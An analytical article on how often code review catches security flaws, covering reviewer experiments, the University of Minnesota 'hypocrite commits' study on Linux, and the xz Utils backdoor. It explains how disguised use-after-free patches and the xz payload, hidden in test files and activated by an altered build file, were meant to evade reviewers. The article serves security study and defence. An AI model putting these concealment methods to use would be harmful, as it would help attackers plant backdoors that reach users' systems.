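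Without any special instruction, 1 of 33 reviewers noticed the leak into the log file and 7 of 33 objected to MD5. When the instructions defined a vulnerability and said that the researchers were interested in security issues, 19 of 41 found the leak and 25 of 41 objected to MD5. These instructions did not say that the code contained a vulnerability, so the reviewers knew less than those who were warned in 2021.

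The counts in *Less is More* imply that a sentence or two telling reviewers to look for security issues tripled the share who found at least one flaw, from 24% (8 of 33) to 72% (84 of 117). The paper reports this as an eightfold increase in the probability of detection, but the eightfold figure is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the number of reviewers who found a flaw divided by the number who did not. The estimate for uninstructed reviewers is rough. One of the 33 found the log leak, so the true rate for that flaw could be well under 1% or as high as about 15%.

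The only uninstructed reviewer who noticed the log leak worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about sensitive data in logs. Others said they had focused on structure and readability. Three said that finding vulnerabilities was not their responsibility, and one of them assumed there would be "some separate security assessment".

Some reviewers received a checklist as well as the instruction. One version had 22 questions adapted from a guide by OWASP, an organisation that publishes advice on web security. The other had seven, all relevant to the change. Neither checklist worked significantly better than the instruction alone. With the short one, 19 of 41 reviewers found the log leak and 28 objected to MD5, compared with 19 and 25 without it.

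One participant's explanation shows why a checklist may fail. The participant did not know that MD5 was so weak and had "estimated during the review that it was a good choice". The warning and the checklist both direct attention, but this reviewer needed to know more about MD5 to answer a question about its strength correctly.

Warnings have a similar effect on people who write code. The 2022 paper describes an experiment in which 40 computer science students had to build password storage. None of the 20 whose instructions left out security stored the passwords safely, but 12 of the 20 who were asked for a secure solution achieved at least some protection. In both reviewing and writing code, many people had relevant knowledge that they did not use until asked.

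### The counts side by side

The table gives the results of the Rice exercise and the two online experiments. For the 2021 experiment, the last column counts reviewers who found the flaw on either the first or second look. For the 2022 experiment, it shows a separate group who had the security instruction but no checklist.

| Test and flaw | Code and time | Found with no warning | Found with a warning |
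|---|---|---|---|
| Bannet and colleagues: about fifteen student hacks | 2,000 lines; one week for two systems | Not tested | At least one of two pairs: all but one hack. Both pairs: about two in three |
| Braz and colleagues (2021): SQL injection | 137 lines; one online session | 52 of 80 (65%) | 65 of 80 (81%) |
| Braz and colleagues (2021): unchecked number of days | 145 lines; one online session | 14 of 66 (21%) | 21 of 66 (32%) |
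| Braz and colleagues (2022): password data in a log file | 160 lines; one online session | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| Braz and colleagues (2022): weak password algorithm | 160 lines; one online session | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |

Detection rates among reviewers who were not warned ranged from 3% to 65%, depending heavily on the flaw. Excluding the best-known textbook vulnerability, about one reviewer in five or fewer found each flaw.

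These rates are for one person reading alone, but a project's catch rate also depends on how many people read each change. If a project drew its reviewers at random from the participants of the 2022 experiment, it would need ten uninstructed reviewers to have a 90% chance that at least one of them objected to MD5, but only three if they had been told to look for security issues. But real colleagues often share training and habits, so a flaw that one of them misses is more likely to get past the next one as well.

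### Which conditions go with higher detection

The evidence is strongest for warning reviewers, because the 2022 experiment assigned the warning at random. How much it helps depends on the flaw. Detection of the log leak rose from almost zero to nearly half, presumably because many programmers know that passwords do not belong in logs and only needed a reason to think about it. Detection of the unchecked number of days improved much less. Those reviewers were harder to help because they had already missed the flaw once, but the warning also gave them no familiar pattern to search for.

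Specialist skill probably matters as much, though the evidence is thinner. Before the 2022 experiment began, the researchers asked two security engineers to review the code without telling them what the flaws were, and each found both. Two people are too few to estimate a rate, and they knew that the subject was security. But only about half of the ordinary reviewers given the security instruction found each flaw. Participants who missed MD5 most often gave lack of knowledge as the reason, with or without that instruction.

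Years of professional programming did not predict who would find the flaws in either experiment. In the 2021 experiment, the better predictors were how often people reviewed code and whether they thought about vulnerabilities when writing it. Thinking about vulnerabilities also predicted who found the log leak in 2022. A project may therefore gain less by assigning a risky patch to its longest-serving programmer than to someone who regularly thinks about attacks.

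The evidence on whether longer reviews catch more flaws is mixed. In the 2022 study, reviewers who spent longer were more likely to find the log leak, and those who reported longer interruptions were less likely to. Time made no clear difference for MD5, which makes sense because spotting it depends on knowing that the algorithm is weak. In the 2021 study, review length did not predict success. Review time was not randomly assigned, so a longer review might reflect a more conscientious reviewer, or one who found more problems and had more comments to write.

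None of these tests varied only the amount of code, so the common belief that small programs are easier to check rests on reasoning, not on these results. The students at Rice read 2,000 lines and did better than the online volunteers did with 160. They had a week, a clear warning and a good memory of the original, which evidently outweighed the extra length. These results are little guide to reviews of 50,000 lines, where no reader can keep the whole program in mind.

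Adding reviewers helps when they miss different things. At Rice, the second pair of reviewers raised detection from about four in five hacks to all but one. The 2021 paper summarises earlier research that found security-focused review of web applications relatively ineffective. The 2022 paper adds that a project may need several reviewers to find a single vulnerability, which can make the method expensive.

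### How far the tests resemble daily review

Daily review looks more like the unwarned condition than the warned one. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 professional developers and surveyed 182 practitioners, and found that most do not immediately mention security when they describe what they focus on in a review. According to a study cited by the 2021 paper, only about 1% of reviewers' comments in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser, concern potential security flaws. That low share may partly reflect how rare vulnerabilities are among all the things worth commenting on.

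People who program with AI assistants must also judge code they did not write. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) observed 14 coding sessions, and only 2 of the 14 participants caught a security problem that the task had not mentioned. One saw that the assistant's code let any user edit anybody's profile because it did not verify the identity supplied in the request. The other asked the assistant about further security concerns and learned of a kind of attack he had not considered. The remaining twelve did not review for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities. The researchers did not plant any flaws, and the sessions may have differed in how many there were to find, so 2 in 14 is not a detection rate. The result does fit the pattern that people rarely look for security problems unless something prompts them.

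The online experiments make detection look easier than it is in practice. The planted flaws were standard examples from a public catalogue of software weaknesses, and nobody had disguised them with a misleading comment or split them between files as Åkesson did in his warhead program. Each change was also short and self-contained.

The researchers also removed people who left no comments on the code. This was a reasonable way to exclude those who were not taking part seriously, but real maintainers also commonly glance at a patch and accept it without comment. Such reviewers would have missed the flaw, so leaving them out raises the measured detection rate.

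Other differences work in the opposite direction. Volunteers had no stake in a fictional vacation system, while a maintainer may have to live with a bad patch for years. The 2021 researchers acknowledge that higher stakes could make people more attentive. Maintainers also know their own code and, unlike the volunteers, can ask the author why a line is necessary. That question would probably have stopped the 2003 change to Linux.

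Like the contests, the two online experiments did not measure how often suspicious reviewers object to harmless code, because no group reviewed a clean version. A project that warned its reviewers about every patch might catch more flaws, but it would also spend time on false alarms. Reviewers might also stop responding to a warning they saw every day, and the experiments tested only a warning that people had just read for the first time.

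In the voting-machine tests, reviewers knew that somebody had hidden a flaw and looked for it. In the online experiments, many reviewers suspected nothing, but the flaws were in plain view. None of these tests gave a deliberately disguised flaw to reviewers who had no idea it might be there, which is the situation a real attacker tries to create. Such a test is hard to run honestly, because maintainers who have agreed to take part expect something.

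## Did the Minnesota patches get past the Linux maintainers?

In August 2020, Qiushi Wu, a doctoral student at the University of Minnesota, and his supervisor, Kangjie Lu, sent disguised flaws to Linux maintainers who did not know they were being tested. None of the flaws got into Linux. Many people believe otherwise, partly because the researchers first announced a success, and partly because hundreds of other patches from the university did go into the kernel, some with unintentional bugs.

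### A flaw with one part missing

In *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, Wu and Lu observe that a vulnerability usually needs several conditions at once. Their main example is the use-after-free, a bug in which a program uses memory it has already freed, or given up. By then the system may have given that memory to something else, perhaps something an attacker controls. The bug needs a line that frees the memory, a line that uses it, and a way for the second to run after the first.

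Wu and Lu call code that meets only some of these conditions an "immature vulnerability". Bug-finding tools tend to miss it because it is still harmless. Maintainers also tend to reject patches that only guard against it. For instance, the kernel's rules for its stable releases require a patch to fix a real bug.

A hypocrite commit fixes something minor while adding the one condition a potential vulnerability lacks. Wu and Lu assumed that a stranger could not get a large change accepted, so they considered only patches of fewer than 30 lines that add no new feature. By their count, the patches they sent each changed fewer than five lines.

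One of their patches exploits the way the kernel keeps track of shared memory. Several parts of the kernel may use the same record of a device, such as a network card, so the kernel counts how many are using it. `get_device` adds one to the count and `put_device` subtracts one. When the count reaches zero, the kernel frees the record automatically.

In the paper's simplified version, a function calls `get_device` and then does some work that may fail. If the work fails, the function reads the device's record to print an error message, then stops without calling `put_device`. The reference count stays one too high, so the kernel never frees the record. The bug is real but minor, since it only wastes memory.

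The hypocrite commit adds the missing `put_device` as the first line of the failure branch. If that call brings the count to zero, the kernel frees the record, and the next line then reads the freed record to print the message. The correct fix puts the same call after the message.

A reviewer sees a patch that adds a forgotten call in roughly the right place. The name `put_device` doesn't suggest that the call can free memory. It does so here only if no other part of the kernel still holds a reference to the device, and the patch doesn't show whether one does.

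This mistake is also easy to make by accident. Wu and Lu found an earlier kernel patch that added the same call to a failure branch for the same kind of reason. The calling code already freed the memory after that failure, so the kernel freed it twice. The bug stayed in Linux for five years.

Wu and Lu wrote tools to find places where such patches would fit, which listed 921 where a patch might free memory too early and 4,657 where it might use memory too late. One researcher looked through 100 of each, picked three that seemed complicated enough to hide a flaw, and finished the experiment within a week. A serious attacker could be much more selective.

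### Five patches under two false names

Wu and Lu write that they sent three patches from a Gmail account unconnected with the university. Once a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, they immediately pointed out the flaw, asked the maintainer not to apply the patch and offered a correct one. They write that the maintainers agreed in all three cases and that none of the flawed patches became a commit. They repeated this account in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work* (2020) after critics objected to the study.

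The emails show a different sequence. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of ten kernel developers, went through them in the spring of 2021 and published its findings on 5 May. Mason, Rostedt and colleagues (2021), in *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, list five patches, sent under the names James Bond and George Acosta:

| Sent in 2020 | Name used | Stated purpose | Real flaw? | Outcome |
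|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August | James Bond | Fix a memory leak | None planted; an ordinary fix sent under the false name by mistake | Ignored |
| 9 August | James Bond | Fix a memory leak in the text console | Yes | Rejected after 7 hours |
| 20 August | George Acosta | Add an error message to an encryption driver | No; the planted flaw did not work | Accepted after a week |
| 20 August | George Acosta | Fix a reference count | Yes | Rejected after 4.5 hours |
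| 21 August | James Bond | Fix a reference count | Yes | Rejected after 6 days |

The Board was not neutral, since two of its members, Greg Kroah-Hartman and Kees Cook, had received the console patch. But Kroah-Hartman reports in his slides, *Trust and the Linux kernel*, that the university confirmed the Board's account as correct. The researchers identified the same five patches in a full-disclosure document on 27 April 2021, once the other people in the email threads had agreed. The programme committee of IEEE S&P (2021), the conference that had accepted the paper, examined that disclosure and gave the same tally of one stray patch, one valid patch and three buggy patches that the Linux developers did not accept.

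The paper describes only three of the four attempts. According to gouttegd (2022), in *Retour sur l’affaire des « patchs hypocrites » de l’Université du Minnesota*, a detailed French account, these are the console patch and the two from George Acosta. The paper omits the reference-count patch of 21 August.

One patch added an error message that read a record from memory. Wu and Lu believed that another part of the kernel, running at the same moment, might already have freed that record. Mason and colleagues explain that the researchers had misunderstood how the kernel manages the type of device involved. The patch was correct. The maintainer accepted it and, when the researchers then asked him about it, told them it was fine. It became a commit, although Wu and Lu's paper presents it as a flawed patch that never did. Maintainers removed it in 2021 only because the kernel does not take contributions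 under a false name.

This patch had no working flaw for reviewers to miss. It can't count as a success for review either, because the maintainer may have approved it without considering the danger the researchers had in mind. It does show that the researchers' safeguard was weak. They relied on having time to stop a patch between a maintainer's approval and its entry into the repository, and the one patch that tested this went in. A working flaw would probably have gone in too, at least for a while.

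The console patch claimed to fix a memory leak that an automated testing tool had reported. When a request for memory failed, the patch freed another block that the console was still using. In the email thread (Bond, 2020, *tty/vt*), the developer Jiri Slaby rejected the patch because it reminded him of a change that kernel developers had reverted in 2019.

The 2019 change was a good-faith attempt at the same fix. Zhang (2019), in *consolemap*, gave nearly the same reason for it, Cook reviewed it, and Kroah-Hartman accepted it. Twelve days after Zhang wrote the patch, Hutchings wrote another to undo it, explaining in *Revert "consolemap"* that the supposed leak was not a leak and that the fix had introduced a real leak and a use-after-free.

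An experienced reviewer and a senior maintainer had approved almost the same mistake a year earlier. Slaby rejected the 2020 version because he remembered the first one, and his reply contains no new analysis of the code. Kroah-Hartman, who had given a talk about the episode, remembered it too. If the researchers had picked any other leak report from their list, the reviewers would have had to work out the problem themselves.

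George Acosta's and James Bond's patches both dealt with reference counts. A reviewer quickly saw that Acosta's patch was wrong and suggested a correction, but got no reply. The maintainer of the driver that Bond's patch changed found that patch incorrect too and proposed another approach, and the sender apologised for the bother. Wu and Lu say they stepped in when a maintainer said a patch looked good, but Mason and colleagues don't mention a maintainer saying that about either patch.

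The researchers also said that the experiment had fixed three real bugs, but the Board's account makes this doubtful. The console leak did not exist, and the researchers ignored the reviewer's advice on George Acosta's reference-count patch and sent no further change in that area.

Wu and Lu had set up a computer to send mail as James Bond, and a genuine bug fix was sent from it by mistake. By the time a maintainer looked at it some weeks later, developers had realised that the name was false, and he ignored the patch. But the reference-count patch of 21 August, sent under the same name, received a normal review with helpful suggestions, even though Kroah-Hartman had remarked "Nice name..." in the console thread eleven days earlier.

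### Stopped, but for what reason?

Mason and colleagues conclude that Linux developers caught or ignored every invalid patch and that the review process worked as intended. They are right about the outcomes, but it is less clear how many reviewers noticed the planted flaws.

The maintainers rejected the patches, but the reasons "were not always the bugs in question", according to Corbet's *An update on the UMN affair* (LWN, 2021). destinyland's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* reproduces the passage. IEEE S&P also wrote that the developers had various reasons, not necessarily related to the bugs.

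error27 (2021), in *Looking back at the UMN episode*, a comment on LWN, recalls the researchers telling him that he had caught some bugs in their patch but missed the use-after-free. He replied that there was no use-after-free, because the calling code still held a reference. They disagreed, and he was still annoyed a year later. His argument suggests he means one of the reference-count patches.

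If he is right, the patch was bad but the planted vulnerability didn't exist, as with the error message, and the experiment had at most two working concealed flaws. If the researchers are right, a reviewer rejected the patch for its other bugs without noticing the concealed flaw, and a more skilful author who avoided those bugs might have got it through. The project was protected either way.

A maintainer who rejects a patch for any sound reason has kept the flaw out, so all three patches count as caught under the usual definition. Three patches are too few to estimate a rate. It also matters that attackers can learn what to tidy up before the next attempt when a patch is rejected for a reason other than the hidden flaw, and that the reviewers treated each sender as a clumsy beginner. Kroah-Hartman asked James Bond to mark the tool's report as invalid so it would not come up again.

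Kroah-Hartman's slides include a qualification that the Board's report lacks. After "All were caught by maintainers" and "Our development model works!", he wrote "We got lucky". He does not explain this on the slide. At least two facts in the record could explain it: Slaby happened to remember an old mistake, and the one patch that a maintainer approved happened to be harmless.

### How a failed attack came to look like a success

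The confusion began with the researchers. According to gouttegd, when Lu announced the paper in November 2020, its abstract said that they had managed to "successfully introduce multiple exploitable use-after-free" bugs in the latest kernel "in a safe way". In the later text, they claimed much less, writing that the flaws never left the email exchanges and "may not be exploitable".

Wu and Lu also did not disclose which patches they had sent, to protect the maintainers' privacy, so outsiders could not check whether the patches had been accepted. When the story broke in April 2021, Slashdot's *Linux Bans University of Minnesota for Sending Buggy Patches* reported that the university had apparently introduced questionable patches into the kernel. A post on the security mailing list oss-sec complained that the researchers had not identified which patches they "succeeded in landing".

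Aditya Pakki, another student in the same research group, had been sending fixes based on a bug-finding tool he was writing. Edge (2021), in *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers*, reports that the developer Leon Romanovsky looked at four of Pakki's accepted patches and judged that three of them added security holes. At that point many developers thought these patches were part of the experiment. They were honest mistakes, but readers of the early coverage could reasonably conclude that deliberate holes had reached Linux users.

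The ethical dispute concerned the deception itself. Lu (2021), in *An open letter to the Linux community*, apologised and explained that the researchers had not asked permission because maintainers who knew about the study would have been on the lookout. Mason and colleagues objected especially to wasting a reviewer's time on teaching a fictitious beginner. After the experiment ended, the university's ethics board had ruled that it was not research on human subjects, but IEEE S&P found that the board had received too little detail and that the study broke accepted guidelines. On 20 April 2021, Kroah-Hartman, believing that one of Pakki's patches was part of a new round of the experiment, told maintainers to reject everything from the university and began removing its earlier work. Wu and Lu withdrew their paper six days later.

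### Catch rates for honest bugs

The paper contains a second study that has attracted less attention and has more data behind it. Wu and Lu collected use-after-free bugs from the kernel's development between January 2015 and August 2020. Some had got into the kernel, and developers fixed them later. Others had appeared in proposed patches, and maintainers had spotted them during review. Wu and Lu then calculated:

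catch rate = bugs blocked in review ÷ (bugs blocked in review + bugs that got in)

"On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software via Hypocrite Commits" presents the result as an estimate of the chance that maintainers will catch a hypocrite commit. But as far as anyone knows, the bugs in the sample were accidental. The rates therefore measure how well kernel review catches mistakes, and they apply to deliberately hidden flaws only to the extent that the two are equally hard to see.

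Wu and Lu broke the figures down by features that they expected to make a bug harder to notice:

| Feature | Why a reviewer may miss the bug | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | 56.6% |
| Error path | The faulty code runs only after something else has failed, so tests rarely reach it | 42.0% |
| Alias | Two names refer to the same memory, and the patch frees it under one and uses it under the other | 38.4% |
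| Implicit release | A function frees memory although its name does not suggest it, as `put_device` can | 36.3% |
| Concurrency | The bug appears only if two pieces of code run at the same time in an unlucky order | 19.4% |

For another feature, in which the program chooses the function to call only as it runs, the paper reports "5/9" instead of a percentage because there were too few cases. It does not give the number of bugs used to calculate the other rates, so readers cannot tell how precise those rates are.

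Maintainers blocked 19.4% of the concurrency bugs, so about four got in for every one they blocked. These bugs are hard for reviewers to spot because each line may be correct on its own. In one honest patch that Wu and Lu describe, the author moved a line above the lock that kept two functions from interfering with each other. The line itself didn't change, but the functions could now run at the same time, and one could free memory that the other was using.

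Maintainers blocked only 56.6% of use-after-free bugs in general, a lower rate than the reputation of kernel review might suggest. That figure seems to cover the whole sample, including bugs with features that make them harder to catch. If so, maintainers blocked more than 56.6% of the bugs without those features.

Wu and Lu also compared how long the bugs stayed in the kernel before someone fixed them. Concurrency bugs lasted longest, followed by those in error paths, implicit releases and aliases. Yet reviewers caught a higher share of the error-path bugs than of the other three kinds. A likely reason is that code that almost never runs can hold a bug for years without anyone seeing a crash, even if the bug is not especially hard to spot in review. Both measures matter to an attacker, who needs a flaw to pass review and then stay in place.

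### Are these rates upper bounds?

Wu and Lu call their catch rates upper bounds. Nobody has found every use-after-free that got into the kernel, so the count of those bugs is too low. Including the undiscovered ones would raise the total and lower the rates.

That reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it assumes that the count of blocked bugs is complete. If Wu and Lu missed some of those, the true catch rate would be higher than the measured one. What matters is which count is less complete. Suppose they found a share *a* of all the blocked bugs and a share *b* of all those that got in. Then

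measured ratio of blocked to merged = (*a* ÷ *b*) × true ratio

The measured rate is an upper bound only if *a* is at least as large as *b*. The effect can be considerable:

| What the researchers missed | True baseline rate | True concurrency rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.6% | 19.4% |
| Half the bugs that got in | 39.5% | 10.7% |
| Half the blocked bugs | 72.3% | 32.5% |
| Half of each | 56.6% | 19.4% |

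Wu and Lu probably missed many bugs that got in. Bugs merged in 2019 or 2020 had little time to surface by August 2020, and some in the sample took years. Wu and Lu also left out bugs found by fuzzing when comparing how long bugs lasted. If they did the same for the catch rates, they undercounted the merged bugs further.

But blocked bugs are also hard to count. When a bug gets in and someone fixes it, the project's history records the fix, usually with an explanation. A blocked bug leaves only an email conversation, and the reviewer has no reason to classify it. In his reply to the console patch, for example, Slaby named the earlier change and rejected the new one, but the term "use-after-free" appears nowhere in the thread. Searching the archive for that term would miss this case, even though the researchers planted the bug themselves. Other reviewers propose a better approach, or the author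 sends a corrected version without saying what was wrong with the old one. Companies also review patches internally before posting them.

Wu and Lu do not describe how they found the blocked bugs, so there is no way to tell whether *a* or *b* was larger. Their method does not support calling the figures upper bounds. They are better read as rough estimates that could be too high or too low. The gap between concurrency bugs and the baseline is more reliable. Even if the researchers had missed half the blocked concurrency bugs and none of the others, the concurrency rate would rise only to 32.5%, still far below the baseline of 56.6%.

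These bugs differ from an attacker's in two more ways. An attacker can choose the type of flaw that reviewers are worst at catching, whereas honest mistakes are spread over all types. But many honest bugs come from people whom reviewers already trust. Wu and Lu looked at 138 publicly listed vulnerabilities introduced by small patches, and maintainers had written 37.3% of those patches. A stranger with a new Gmail address may get a closer reading, though maintainers had written an even larger share, 47.8%, of a sample of 500 small patches of all kinds.

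### What the re-review found

When Kroah-Hartman set out to remove the university's earlier contributions, he created an unplanned test of how many honest flaws had passed review. About 95 kernel developers went back over the accepted commits. Mason and colleagues sort 435 of them as follows:

- 349 were correct.
- 39 needed repair.
- 25 had been wrong, but other developers had already fixed or removed them.
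- 12 no longer mattered, because the code they changed was gone.
- 9 dated from before the research group existed.
- 1 was wrong, and its author had asked for its removal.

The totals are slightly uncertain. gouttegd counted 442 commits in the Board's list, 364 of them correct, and suggests that somebody extended the list without updating the summary. The 39 also appear to include the error-message patch, which the report calls valid. Without that patch, 64 of the remaining 434 were wrong, or about 15%. In his slides, Kroah-Hartman puts the share of incorrect patches at about 20% and calls the patches' overall quality very poor.

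The quality of the university's patches may not have been so unusual. Kroah-Hartman's slides also show that 17% of all kernel commits in 2021 were labeled as fixes for earlier commits. The share of faulty commits could be higher or lower, since one bad commit can need several fixes and many bugs never get one, but the figure suggests that a large share of the commits Linux maintainers accept later need correction. The university's patches arguably should have done better than average, because most were small repairs.

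The 15% covers only patches that maintainers accepted, so it is not a catch rate. Calculating a catch rate would also require counting the wrong patches from the same group that maintainers rejected, which the Board did not do. Not every wrong patch creates a vulnerability, either. Nearly all the patches dealt with clean-up after errors in obscure drivers, where a mistake may do little harm.

The re-review gives an idea of how many wrong commits ordinary development catches after they are merged. Developers found 63 wrong commits in total. They had dealt with 25 of these (40%) before anyone had reason to suspect the people who submitted them, and found the other 38 only in the re-review. The re-reviewers knew which commits to check and, much like the warned reviewers in the online experiments, had been told to expect trouble. They probably didn't find everything either.

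Kroah-Hartman first listed 190 commits for removal because they came from University of Minnesota addresses. Developers reviewed them and found most acceptable, and by late April Corbet counted 42 still due for removal. Rejecting work by its origin would have thrown out a good deal of sound code and missed the planted patches, which came from Gmail addresses.

The Minnesota group therefore got some 64 wrong patches into Linux by accident, but none of the three planted patches that really contained a flaw. Much of the difference comes from volume, since the group had hundreds of good-faith patches accepted and made only four bad-faith attempts. The sender's address may also matter. Edge suggested that a maintainer might check a simple fix less carefully if it came from a university address, which the planted patches did not. The group's honest mistakes support the paper's central claim, that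 small and plausible fixes can carry bugs past kernel reviewers, better than its experiment does. But nobody chose where those mistakes occurred. An attacker needs a flaw that both passes review and can be exploited, and nobody in this case showed that they could produce one on purpose.

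## How did the xz utils backdoor get in, and who could have stopped it?

In February 2024 somebody using the name Jia Tan put a working backdoor into xz Utils, a set of compression tools that many Linux systems rely on. Pre-release versions of Debian and Fedora shipped it until a Microsoft engineer noticed it in late March. Unlike anyone in the Minnesota case, Jia Tan got a deliberate, exploitable flaw onto users' machines. But the file that activated the backdoor was never in the repository that reviewers read.

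### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Lasse Collin had maintained xz Utils since 2009, largely alone and without pay. The programmer Russ Cox reconstructed the attack in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). Jia Tan first appeared on 29 October 2021 with a patch that added a settings file for text editors. More small patches followed, and Cox sees nothing wrong with them even in hindsight. Collin first accepted one of Jia Tan's patches in February 2022.

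That April, someone called Jigar Kumar began complaining that one of Jia Tan's patches was still waiting, though Collin had already accepted four others. In May, someone called Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Collin apologised for being slow and said Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. In June, Kumar wrote that there would be no progress until xz had a new maintainer. Collin replied that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens sympathised and suggested that Collin hand over some of the work. On 29 June, Collin told the list that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

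Cox thinks the people who complained were probably fakes. He cites the journalist Brian Krebs, who noticed that many of their email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked databases. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) examined 1,020 commits, 2,944 GitHub events and 307 mailing-list messages from the project. It counted eight new people on the mailing list in the months when Jia Tan was gaining Collin's trust, six of whom were never active again. It found no direct link between the accounts.

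By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could write to the repository without asking anyone. Cox dates Collin's last release to 11 January 2023 and Jia Tan's first to 18 March. Much of Jia Tan's work in those years was routine, and Przymus and Durieux found that more of it was documentation and translations than program code. Jia Tan also answered users' questions, announced releases and set up the project on GitHub, where the form for reporting problems gave Jia Tan's email address instead of Collin's. In January 2024 the project's website moved to GitHub too. By then, a user who found something odd in xz would probably have reported it to the attacker.

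Collin had kept checking Jia Tan's code. After the attack he reread all of it, and his notes on Tukaani, the project's website, list many ordinary mistakes he had corrected at the time. He had fixed a memory leak in one test, reverted a change he disliked, and noticed that a cleanup from early 2023 had broken a rarely used option.

### The pieces of the backdoor

The attacker's target was sshd, the program that lets people log in to a Linux machine over a network. It is part of OpenSSH, which does not use xz. But Debian, Fedora and some other distributions modify sshd to signal systemd, the program that starts a machine's services, when it is ready. The modified sshd used a systemd library that loaded liblzma, the compression library in xz Utils, so code from xz ran inside the login service. Arch Linux and Gentoo do not modify sshd in this way, so their users did not have this problem.

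The backdoor had to run before sshd locked the tables in memory that record where its functions are. In June 2023 an account named Hans Jansen sent two patches that made this possible. They applied ifunc, a feature that lets a program choose the fastest version of a function as it starts up, to the routine that computes checksums. This made the routine slightly faster. Collin reworked the patches and Jia Tan merged them. Przymus and Durieux say it is still unclear whether Jansen meant them as an honest improvement. The account did little else until March 2024, when it returned to urge Debian to adopt the backdoored release.

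The backdoor's machine code arrived on 23 February 2024, inside two files that Jia Tan added as test data. A compression library needs many unusual test files, including damaged ones, to check that it can handle them. The project's notes had explained for years that many of these files were made by hand and that there was "no better 'source code' than the files themselves". In *The xz attack shell script* (2024), Cox shows that one of the two files matched its description as an archive with a corrupt middle section. The corruption was a simple swap of certain characters, and reversing the swap produced a working script.

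Jia Tan published version 5.6.0 the next day. The release tarball contained a build file, `build-to-host.m4`, that was missing from the repository. Packagers expect to find such files, because many projects generate them with standard tools when they package a release. But Jia Tan had changed some lines in this copy of a common helper file. When a packager built the software, those lines searched the source folder for a pattern that occurred only in the corrupt test file, unscrambled the script inside it and ran it. The script then extracted the machine code from the other test file and added it to liblzma.

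Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, the message that disclosed the attack, that the script inserted the backdoor only on 64-bit PC hardware and only while building a package in Debian's or Red Hat's format. Freund thought the last condition was probably meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce. A developer who downloaded the repository and compiled it got a clean library.

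Once sshd loaded the altered library, the hidden code replaced sshd's function for verifying RSA keys, a common kind of login credential. The attacker held a private key, a secret number that nobody else could guess. Przymus and Durieux explain that anyone with that key could run commands before logging in, or log in with any password. Everyone else's logins worked as before, so a tester could not have found the backdoor by trying passwords. This is the explicit kind of backdoor that Thomas and Francillon describe. The code had no innocent explanation, so the attacker relied on nobody finding it.

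Accounts of when the attack on the code began differ by a month. Cox starts with the binary files on 23 February. Przymus and Durieux give 22 January, and Collin's notes also describe a January commit as preparation. Both sources count eight malicious commits. These seem to exclude a separate act of sabotage in late February, because Collin counts them as the commits he would have to drop to remove the malicious files.

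### Who could have noticed what

Each piece was visible to somebody:

| Piece | Where it was | Who could have seen it | What they would have had to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ifunc patches, June 2023 | Repository | Collin, who reworked them | A speed improvement also let library code run before sshd locked its tables |
| Machine code in test files, February 2024 | Repository, in unreadable form | Collin and anyone following the project | Nobody had shown how the files were made |
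| The altered build file | Release tarballs only | Packagers at the distributions | One of many expected extra files differed from the standard copy |
| The replaced key check | Running copies of sshd | Testers and users of pre-release systems | Memory errors, or unexplained processor use |

To stop the backdoor, Collin would have had to distrust a colleague of two years. He could have insisted on a program that generates the test files, which he now wants before he adds such files again. Freund wrote that no test in version 5.6.0 used the planted files, which would have been a clue. But according to Collin's notes, the project's test script tries every file in the folder. Collin knows the script better, so this clue was probably not there.

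To catch the change in the tarball, Collin would have had to rebuild the release himself and compare it with the one Jia Tan had published. The repository contained one trace of the altered build file, a commit that made Git ignore any file of that name. Collin still considers that commit correct, because the standard tools put a file of that name in every developer's folder.

On 11 January 2024, Collin renamed a source file while tidying up, and may have unknowingly disrupted the attackers' work. The hidden script checks for the new name, and Cox infers that the attackers had been working on the script for some time and had to fix it after Collin's change.

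Packagers were the only people outside the project who would normally handle the altered build file. Checking the release's signature would not have helped them, because Jia Tan was authorized to sign releases and had signed this one. They could have compared the tarball with the repository, but even an honest xz release would have had extra files, so they would also have had to compare each extra file with its official version.

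Cox later compared the altered copy with the original. The altered copy has a higher version number, a newer copyright year and a handful of changes that he calls "inscrutable" but not out of place. He judges the whole thing "fairly plausible" to anyone who checked. A closer look, however, reveals a command that searches every file in the project for an odd string of symbols, which a file with this purpose should not need to do.

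Packagers mostly checked whether the new version worked. In *Please sync xz-utils 5.6.0-0.2 from Debian experimental*, Nader (2024) asked Ubuntu to adopt the release five days after it came out. He had measured 60% faster decompression on ordinary PCs and expected the tests to pass because nearly all of them had passed with the first upload. Speed and passing tests are sensible reasons to update a compression tool, but checking them would not reveal a backdoor.

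The attacker also lobbied Linux packagers. Jia Tan began writing to Richard Jones, a Fedora packager, on 27 February. A reply to Freund's Mastodon account, AndresFreundTec, quotes a packager who had heard from the backdoor's apparent author for several weeks about xz's "great new features". On 28 March, Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to take version 5.6.1, describing it in the Launchpad request *Please sync xz-utils 5.6.1-1 (main) from Debian unstable (main)* as a release that only fixed bugs.

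The distributions had their best chance to catch the backdoor on 4 March, when Red Hat's test systems began to report errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks running programs for memory misuse. The errors were in the function through which the backdoor started. Freund's explanation is that the hidden code was written for a different memory layout.

On 8 March, Jia Tan committed a supposed fix that Cox calls a misdirection, "but an effective one". The real fix came a day later, when Jia Tan replaced the two test files. According to the commit message, the old files contained random data from Jia Tan's own machine, and anyone could reproduce the new ones. Version 5.6.1 came out the same day.

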